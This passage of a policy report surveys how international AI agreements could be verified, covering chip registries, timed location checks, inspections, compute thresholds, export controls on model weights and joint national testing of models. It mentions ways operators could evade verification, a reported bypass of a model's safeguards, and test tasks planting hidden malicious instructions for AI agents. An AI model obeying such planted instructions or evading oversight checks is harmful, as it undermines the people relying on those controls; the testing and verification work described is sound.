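Inspectors would therefore need to know where the chips are, what they are running, and whether anyone has more at a hidden site. Even at a known data centre, the operator can cheat by describing a job falsely or by not declaring it at all, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

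### Registering and locating chips

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number at the factory and then every change of owner or site. This is practical because a few firms could supply most of the entries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processor chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to register. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular data centres. It looked only for large sites, so a government with access to sales records could do better.

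With a registry, officials could also demand to see randomly selected chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had smuggled the chip to another country would struggle to get it back in time. The burden on honest owners would be small, because data centres already remove faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its chips a year.

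To check a chip's location remotely, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into it, and the server times the exchange. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested or the owner may have added a delay. If officials assume ordinary internet speeds when they estimate the distance, a fast private line can make a distant chip look close. An owner who extracted the secret key could also have another machine answer in the chip's place.

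Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for an industry of this size. However, the method cannot track a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network, and smugglers can divert chips before then.

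The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and in November its supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill. The American chip industry's association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could track its chips.

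### Inspecting a data centre

Before an inspection, the operator would send the export papers, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks. Inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the list, photograph what they found and report any discrepancy. This requires no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that governments could begin such inspections immediately if they let inspectors in, and that physical access can often replace devices that nobody has built yet.

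But serial numbers are easy to fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they set up non-working copies of the missing servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on and have the chips identify themselves with their secret keys.

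An owner who knows an inspection is coming can more easily stage what the inspector sees. The blogger Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill describes audits as "periodic", so an owner could prepare for them, and that the Commerce Department could choose another method instead. A remote inspection would be cheaper than a visit. The inspector would direct staff through the building by video and ask them to open a particular rack or hold up a code. But software can now generate convincing video in real time, so a remote inspection provides weaker evidence.

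### Checking what the chips run

A chip in the right place may still be running a forbidden job. The main proposal for detecting this, which goes back to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, is to repeat a sample of the work:

1. The operator logs every job and saves copies of each model at intervals during training, with the code and data used in between.
2. Verifiers choose some of these intervals at random.
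3. A separate computer that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the training and compares the result with the next copy.
4. Verifiers add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done, using power readings among other evidence.

The site passes if the unexplained computing time is too short for a banned run. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. If its records accounted for 95 per cent of those operations, the rest would still be enough for six runs at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. To pass, the site would need records that account for more than 99 per cent.

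The two sides would also need a computer that neither could tamper with or use to steal the other's models, and no such computer exists. Repeating an AI calculation does not always give exactly the same result, so verifiers would have to tolerate small differences. Baker and colleagues also write that no one has solved the problem of detecting code and data designed to pass the test falsely.

Limits on connections would avoid much of this difficulty. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but allow only a slow link to the outside. These chips could still answer users' questions in text, but could not efficiently join thousands of others in a training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because inspectors would not need to see any code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another design, which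 would record the traffic between a whole data centre and the outside world as raw evidence for later checks.

The chips could also measure their own work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and they offer weak protection against an owner who wants to cheat. One proposed replacement would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block would have an allowance that ran down as the chip worked, and would need a new licence when the allowance ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another proposal would put a supervising processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case.

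| Method | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Declared chips are present and working | Usable now, with the host's consent |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Possible with existing technology, but incomplete for old chips |
| Timed location check | Roughly where a connected chip is | Prototype |
| Classifying jobs by power use and traffic | Whether a job looks like AI training | 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests, but unproven against cheating |
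| Repeating sampled work | Whether a declared job ran as described | Research, with no trusted computer to run it on |
| Tamper-proof measurement on the chip | How many operations the chip performed | Designs without working prototypes |

Ansari reviewed 20 verification mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine several independent layers, including staff interviews and whistleblower protection, which need no new hardware. A cheater would have to defeat every layer. However, the layers would be less independent if one government controlled both the staff and the building.

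### How far the chemical model fits

*Declarations* would transfer well to AI chips. Because every chip has its own serial number, a registry could compare sales and inventories more precisely than the OPCW compares countries' trade figures. But once an ink maker has used up its thiodiglycol, nobody can turn that batch into mustard gas, while a chip used to forecast the weather can train a banned model the same day. Operators would therefore have to declare computing jobs as well as equipment. The American AI company Anthropic took a voluntary step in this direction with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how it divides its computing power. It also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

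*Routine visits* would have a similar purpose to those at chemical plants, but inspectors would look for missing computing time instead of missing precursors. The number of large sites also seems manageable. A 2023 estimate, probably too low, was that between 335 and 1,325 data centres drew more than 10 megawatts. Two visits a year are enough for a thiodiglycol plant, but they would reveal little about how a data centre was used in between. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous access at first.

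*Short-notice visits* suit AI chips less well. The chemical treaty's notice of up to five days may be too short to remove every trace of a nerve agent. In the same time, the operator of a data centre could delete a model and its records, and the chips would hold no evidence of what they had computed. A visit could still reveal an undeclared building full of chips, but to learn how the chips had been used, inspectors would need records that the host could not alter.

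*Managed access* has a promising counterpart in AI. Chemical inspectors can set their instruments to report only listed substances. Similarly, some AI chips can already run software in a protected area, so two governments could approve a test and see only its result. However, AI companies have a much bigger secret to protect. A chemical sample might help a competitor work out a process, whereas someone who copies the model weights has the finished product. No company would let its weights be sent to two foreign laboratories for analysis, as the OPCW does with samples. Each government would also distrust a monitoring device built by the other. Ansari proposes settling for devices that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, instead of devices that make it impossible.

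Of the features of chemical controls, *quantity thresholds* fit AI worst. Making a tonne of mustard gas takes as much thiodiglycol today as it did in 1997, but the computing needed to train an AI model of a given capability keeps falling.

### A threshold that loses its meaning

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that AI developers' methods become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year later. The table converts the operations needed into the number of H100s, each drawing about one kilowatt, that could perform them in a month.

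| Time | Operations needed | H100s for one month | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10<sup>26</sup> | 97,000 | 97 megawatts |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16,000 | 16 megawatts |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2,700 | 2.7 megawatts |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 450 | 0.45 megawatts |

Smaller hidden sites are harder for inspectors to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually spot a data centre of 10,000 H100s by its large cooling plant. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In the table, the training run needs fewer than 10,000 chips after about 15 months. The operator could also take longer,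 use newer chips or spread the work over several small sites. Inspectors would then face a problem like the one that defeated the biological talks, where the forbidden activity could fit in a single room.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide sites. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A registry that tracked every new chip from the factory would help more than better satellites, because a secret site needs chips.

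The sixfold rate is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains multiply to about 44 times in six years, or a little less than doubling each year. At that pace, the drop to 10,000 chips would take more than three and a half years. But their largest runs used only 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and they did not test methods that companies keep secret.

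Leading companies may already need less computing than regulators assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most therefore apparently fall below the threshold in California's law. Kaplan added that public estimates had usually been too high.

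*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. A commenter replied that the statement covers most models, so the strongest could still have needed more, and that the outcome depends on how much computing power dangerous capabilities require. Both points are fair. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> now looks too high to cover many frontier models, but Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Restricting chips would slow developers down even if no single limit separated safe models from dangerous ones.

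Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more sites and more ordinary users. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would be far harder to police than hardware. Kaplan discusses a different kind of limit, first proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. These limits would not go out of date as training became more efficient, because loss measures the result of training. But pretraining loss does not reflect the later training that teaches models to write code or solve scientific problems, and inspectors would have to test the model itself instead of counting chips.

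### What middle powers could contribute

The chip registry would depend on companies outside the United States and China: TSMC in Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and ASML in the Netherlands. Their governments could make reporting a condition of doing business. This is probably the strongest contribution any middle power could make, because the two superpowers could not easily replace it. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with a council of only the United States and China, but mentions adding states with "specific leverage" over AI development.

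Countries without such companies could supply inspectors. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from Australia's Lowy Institute, argues that Australia would be a credible verifier because it has no leading AI developer to protect and no advanced programme that could use a rival's secrets. It concedes that China would not see an American ally as neutral. The same objection would now apply to Finland, which was neutral when it developed its chemical methods but joined NATO in 2023. A team of inspectors from several countries would be easier to accept than a team from any one country.

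Middle powers could also provide places to test the methods, as the Netherlands and Germany did with their air bases before the chemical treaty. Australia has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, and the Lowy Institute suggests installing monitoring equipment in some of them as a voluntary trial. Researchers could run a disguised training job among ordinary ones and see whether several teams, given the same power readings, could find it. This would be the nearest equivalent to Finland's interlaboratory comparisons and would provide evidence about cheating that current tests lack.

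Hardware research would take longer. British universities already work on the subject, including Chester, where Ansari is based. But Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into wide use. If work began in 2027, the controls would become widespread between 2032 and 2035.

Government programmes are at an early stage. Australia has a safeguards office that covers nuclear and chemical verification, and an AI Safety Institute that tests models. The institute was announced in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years. The Lowy Institute found that nothing connected the two bodies and urged the government to fund a joint research programme. In November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to explore demonstrations of new AI hardware and to share methods for testing models, according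 to the British Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement is not binding and does not mention verifying the use of AI chips.

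## 2023 to 2026: controls on model weights and model access

Inspectors who count chips learn little about where a finished model goes, because its weights can leave a data centre over an ordinary internet connection. Governments have long licensed exports of some software and know-how, so their rules already cover certain AI models. Those rules depend on what a developer built the model for and whether it is public, and hardly at all on how capable it is.

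### How export law classifies a model

According to SIPRI, a trained model can count either as software or as technology, which in export law means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Software needs a licence if it is on a control list or was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that put it on the list, so information that is merely useful does not need one. Governments interpret these phrases differently, so they could classify the same model differently.

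Information in the public domain, basic scientific research and software on general sale are generally exempt. Catch-all controls can still apply to an unlisted model destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

Suppose a Swedish company trains a model to recognise tanks in images from a guided missile's infrared camera. The missile is on the military control list, and the company collected and labelled the training images for this purpose. The model is specially designed for a listed item, so the company needs a licence to send it to a missile maker abroad, even by email. It may need one for the labelled images too. It probably does not need one for the learning algorithm, which works equally well on non-military images.

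Suppose a French company publishes the weights of a general language model. The company did not design the model for a listed item, no listed item requires it, and the weights are public. A foreign missile maker can therefore download it without needing permission. If the company's engineers then privately adapt the model for the missile, the adapted version may need a licence.

Neither example covers a powerful general model whose developer keeps the weights secret. Before 2025, exporting such a model normally required no licence because it was not designed for a weapon. Most of the leading American models were of this kind.

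Enforcement is difficult even where the law is clear, because investigators need audits and digital forensics to detect and prove a violation. SIPRI adds that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

### The American rule of January 2025

The United States first put the weights of general-purpose AI models on a control list in the last days of the Biden administration, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Entry 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sending them to any other country required a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The bureau argued that a single leak could be permanent, because a thief could copy the file anywhere. Whoever had the file could also remove the developer's safeguards more easily than an ordinary user.

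The rule had three main exemptions:

- Published weights needed no licence, whatever the size of the model.
- A company could train a published model further without bringing it under control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of the control threshold, whichever was higher.
- An unpublished model was exempt if it was less powerful than the best published one.

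The last exemption would have raised the threshold automatically as better models were published. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an unpublished model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer need a licence. The bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free. Even without that exemption, the rule would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, which by Kaplan's account took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

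Companies with headquarters in 18 partner countries and territories could receive controlled weights without a licence if they met specified security standards. Seventeen of the 18 belong to the Australia Group, and the other is Taiwan. But 24 other members of the Australia Group, including Poland, Switzerland and India, were not on the list. A government could therefore be trusted with the group's confidential information about refused exports while companies headquartered in its country did not qualify for the AI exemption.

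The rule also covered models trained abroad. If a French company had trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips, the United States would have claimed authority over the weights because the chips were made with American technology. The company would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a Polish company, even though both countries are in the EU's single market.

Online use was exempt from the controls. A customer in Warsaw could still send questions to an American model and read the answers, because the weights stayed on the developer's servers. The bureau wanted foreigners to benefit from the models without being able to obtain the weights.

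Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The control on weights was therefore never tested in practice.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had the same underlying abilities with fewer safeguards and was open only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so it shut both models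 down for everyone within hours.

The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, who said that a partner trusted by both sides (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated the method and that it could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the government did not publish its evidence.

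The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment for particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

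In the last week of June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its future frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of ways around the safeguards. An executive order earlier that month had made such early access voluntary. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that path, which makes the arrangement look less voluntary.

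| | Rule of January 2025 | Directive of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Unpublished weights above a set amount of training | Two named models from one company |
| Online use by foreigners | Allowed | Barred |
| Treatment of allies | 18 partners exempt if they met security standards | No exemptions |
| Foreign staff of American developers | Exempt | Barred |
| Form | Published, with a period for comment | Private letter |
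| How it ended | Withdrawn two days before the main compliance date | Lifted after 18 days |

### What the allies could do about it

Britain asked for an exemption over the weekend after the letter. It had a good case, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of an exemption (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

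Other governments concluded that they needed alternatives. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to diversify, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026). At the G7 summit in Evian that week, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that his country would not buy models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", DW reported. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called there for broad access to American models. The European Commission had already proposed measures to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology earlier in June, so the US directive strengthened an existing policy.

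Brookings pointed out that the order undercut the administration's strategy of spreading American AI abroad. Allies had no procedure for contesting it, whereas an Australia Group member that refuses an export explains its decision to any fellow member that wants to approve the same sale. The Group's control list also applies to every maker of a listed item, while the June letter singled out one company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities.

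### Is using a model an export?

A control on weights would have affected very few of Fable's users. Rozenshtein notes that when a model is served over the internet, its weights never leave the developer's machines, so the control would have reached only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have been needed to fix the problem. To cut off customers, the government had to treat use of the model as an export.

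That is a doubtful reading of the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that letting a foreigner in the United States see controlled technology counts as an export only if the technology is "released", which officials have traditionally understood to mean handing over something like source code. Fable users get answers to their questions but never see the weights. American regulators had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

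The government's best reply is that a rival with access to a model can copy its abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this. But in a similar case, American rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code. Another theory is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a listed cyber weapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole.

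A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted it a week later, so the legal question is still open. Access proved easy to cut and restore, but nobody can recall weights once they have been copied. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The order showed that a company's servers can also be a chokepoint, though a crude one, because Anthropic could not bar foreigners without barring Americans.

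### Know-how, software and DNA in the Australia Group

The Australia Group faced some of these problems before AI companies did. Its controls on know-how cover only information tied to a listed item, such as drawings of a fermenter, and exempt public information, such as a microbiology textbook. This approach suits a narrow AI model, such as one trained on private data to improve the production of a listed nerve agent precursor, but not a general model that can provide some information on weapons chemistry along with law, cookery and many other subjects. Know-how passed between people also spreads slowly, because an engineer can train only a few people at a time and they need practice, whereas a copied model works as well as the original immediately.

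Genetic material is a closer comparison. The group's lists cover both a listed toxin and the DNA that encodes it, including chemically made DNA. They do not cover information that is already public, such as the smallpox virus genome, which scientists published in the 1990s and anyone can download. An attacker would still have to turn the sequence into DNA and the DNA into a virus, so the group controls certain machines that assemble DNA and some of the software that runs them.

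For AI, the next step is running the model, which requires chips. A single server can run many of the larger open models, and the same server could also be used for ordinary work such as a bank's accounting. Governments are therefore much less likely to notice someone running a model than an order for DNA from a dangerous virus. At their June 2026 meeting, the Australia Group's members discussed the benefits and risks of AI but announced no controls on models.

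### A list that would keep expiring

A supplier group for AI could agree on a list of models whose weights need a licence, but it would first have to decide what to do about open weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed models. If the group exempted any closed model that an open one had overtaken, as the American rule did, each model added to the list would come off it within months. Without that exemption, the group would still require licences for closed models when buyers could download open ones that were as good.

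The Australia Group can tolerate suppliers outside its membership because a company that sells a tonne of precursor supplies only one buyer, who will need more. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and keep them permanently. An export control list for model weights that China did not adopt would therefore mostly restrain companies in member countries, and China is unlikely to join a group whose other members also restrict chip exports to keep it behind in AI.

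A delay of a few months can still be useful. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could make lasting repairs to their software before others had comparable models. Delay is less useful against biological misuse, because instructions for growing a pathogen are just as dangerous a year later. Governments would have to use the time to tighten controls on DNA orders and equipment. A control list would also give governments few sales to refuse, since the leading American companies seldom sell their best weights and move them abroad mainly to run them in foreign data centres.

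### Controlling customers and guarding the file

End-use controls suit online access better than weights. A company that runs its own model knows who is paying, can watch for suspicious requests and can cut off a customer at any time, which a seller of fermenters cannot do. An "is informed" letter that named specific customers, as such letters usually do, would not have required a global shutdown. Governments could also tell one another which customers they had barred, much as the Australia Group's members report refused licences.

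As with chemicals, a barred customer can set up a new company or buy through a reseller. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may also have to check internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a controlled model without anyone noticing. Governments would also have to agree on what to refuse. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, but SIPRI finds no comparable agreement on which military and security uses of AI are unacceptable. It suggests that states begin by naming some unacceptable uses, such as fully autonomous weapons. A barred customer can also download an open model, so these controls matter only for abilities that open models do not yet have.

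Common security standards look more promising, because they apply before anyone has copied the weights. Governments could require data centres that hold unpublished weights to limit who can access them, restrict how much data can leave the building and submit to outside tests. The American rule of 2025 already made security a condition of receiving weights without a licence. Middle powers that host data centres could enforce such standards on their own territory without judging any buyer's intentions, and developers have commercial reasons to want them. The standards would not restrict published models or prevent distillation. Protecting a closed model would be useful only while it remained ahead of others, but the developer's next model would need the same protection.

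Allies would presumably want reliable access to American models in return for guarding their weights. Hosting the weights would not secure that access. Even if Fable's weights had been in a French data centre in June, Anthropic would still have had to obey the order and switch the model off. An open-weight model that users had already downloaded would have kept running. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, responded to the shutdown by calling for European open-weight models, and companies hurried to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of such models.

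## 2023 to 2026: national institutes test AI models together

An export licence controls where an AI model may go, but to learn what the model can do, a government has to test it or take the developer's word for it. Britain founded the first national institute for such tests, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and the United States set up its own at about the same time. By May 2024, the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and had announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart.

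Governments meeting in Seoul that month agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and in November 2024 their institutes launched a network in San Francisco. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The same ten were still members in July 2026. Every member except the United States is a middle power or, in the EU's case, a union of them. China and Russia are not members, although both have laboratories in the OPCW's network.

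Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In December the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

### The American role

The United States helped lead the network's first joint test and did not take part in the next two, but it remains a member. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published the members' shared views on good testing practice (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). The network's later guidance draws heavily on an American text.

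The American institute has become weaker. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026), and the previous director had lasted only days. By November it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head. Two former officials said the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Critics fear the White House could tone down findings to suit the industry, while others hope the connection will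 bring the institute more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

In August the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It had not published the framework by September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)), and later refused to release key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Other countries' institutes therefore cannot check or copy the American method.

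### Three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the institutes used easy, well-known question sets because they wanted to compare testing methods, not to learn anything new about the model.

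| Institute | School mathematics (correct answers) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The first mathematics results differed by more than five percentage points, although all three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples before each question. Singapore and the United States had used the same eight. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that their software picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed both problems, the gap shrank to 1.6 points. If Singapore had tested the model alone, it would probably have reported a score six points too low.

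The reading results differed for another reason. They were measured by F1 score, which rewards accurate and complete answers. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining its instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the others are probably closer to what a casual user would get. In chemistry, by contrast, a laboratory that prepares a sample more carefully gets a more accurate result.

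### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, and the network presented the first results in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from every member except the United States tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or with breaches of privacy or copyright, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Human graders accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models' safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

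Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and the participating institutes supplied people to grade the answers. A third AI model graded the same answers. Its grades differed from the human graders' on more than 5 per cent of answers in six languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. In the most common type of disagreement, the AI grader accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. For example, when a user asked about DNA-testing a lock of a named man's hair, the tested model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended legal advice. The AI grader accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the test.

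The human graders were not fully reliable either, and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The Canadian institute also found that some prompts no longer tested anything under Canadian law. One concerned the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land", which expired in Canada in 2016. Whether an AI model's answer is acceptable can therefore depend on where the user lives, whereas a chemical such as sarin is the same compound in every country.

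### Testing agents

The same nine members took part in the third exercise, which the network published in July 2025. It tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the network's largest exercise so far. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on hacking.

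Singapore's part tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that mistakes could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but exposed the agent to a hidden malicious instruction, for instance in a file it had to read. One model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the other 23 per cent. These figures do not measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail by botching a harmless task. An agent could also appear safe because it was incompetent. One model resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian institute suspected that it was just bad at following instructions in Farsi, and expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

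Two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, which was even more often than in the second exercise. South Korea repeated some tests at eleven temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is, and found no significant difference in safety.

For the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 tasks from two public collections, with ten attempts at each, and then varied one setting at a time. Adding instructions, removing a tool and doubling the text allowance made little difference. Raising the temperature made one of the models less successful. The choice of task collection mattered most. In 2024 better instructions had coincided with a much higher reading score, so testers cannot assume that a setting that made no difference in one test will make none in another.

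Chance also strongly affected the results. On about half the tasks in the easier collection, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a laboratory that made only one attempt at a task could easily have reported the opposite result. Faults in the test environment occurred in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One task referred to a file that did not exist, which alone caused four failures in ten attempts.

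### Singapore's contribution

Singapore and Britain are the only countries that helped lead all three exercises. Singapore wrote the grading guides for the second and for its part of the third, ran most of the language tests and provided the software for them, Moonshot. Singapore and South Korea have also tested agents together on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* reports that some agents completed their task correctly but mishandled data.

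Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that work like this can give a middle power influence over the largest states. Nobody can fully explain how a modern AI model reaches its answers, so governments have to rely on audits and certificates. The United States and China may accept those of a third country more readily than each other's. This is plausible, and Singapore has good relations with both. But China does not belong to the network, and the United States took no part in the two exercises in which Singapore did the most. Singapore's influence on testing has so far reached mainly other middle powers.

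### Compared with the chemical laboratories

| | Chemical laboratories | National AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Common procedures | Detailed methods for each kind of sample | A first guide, for automated tests only |
| Blind reference samples | In every proficiency test | None in the joint exercises |
| Accreditation | Required, along with good results in three consecutive tests | None, though schemes exist for commercial testers |
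| Several laboratories per case | At least two for every sample taken off site | Occasionally, by arrangement |
| Loss of status | Suspension after a bad result | No status to lose |

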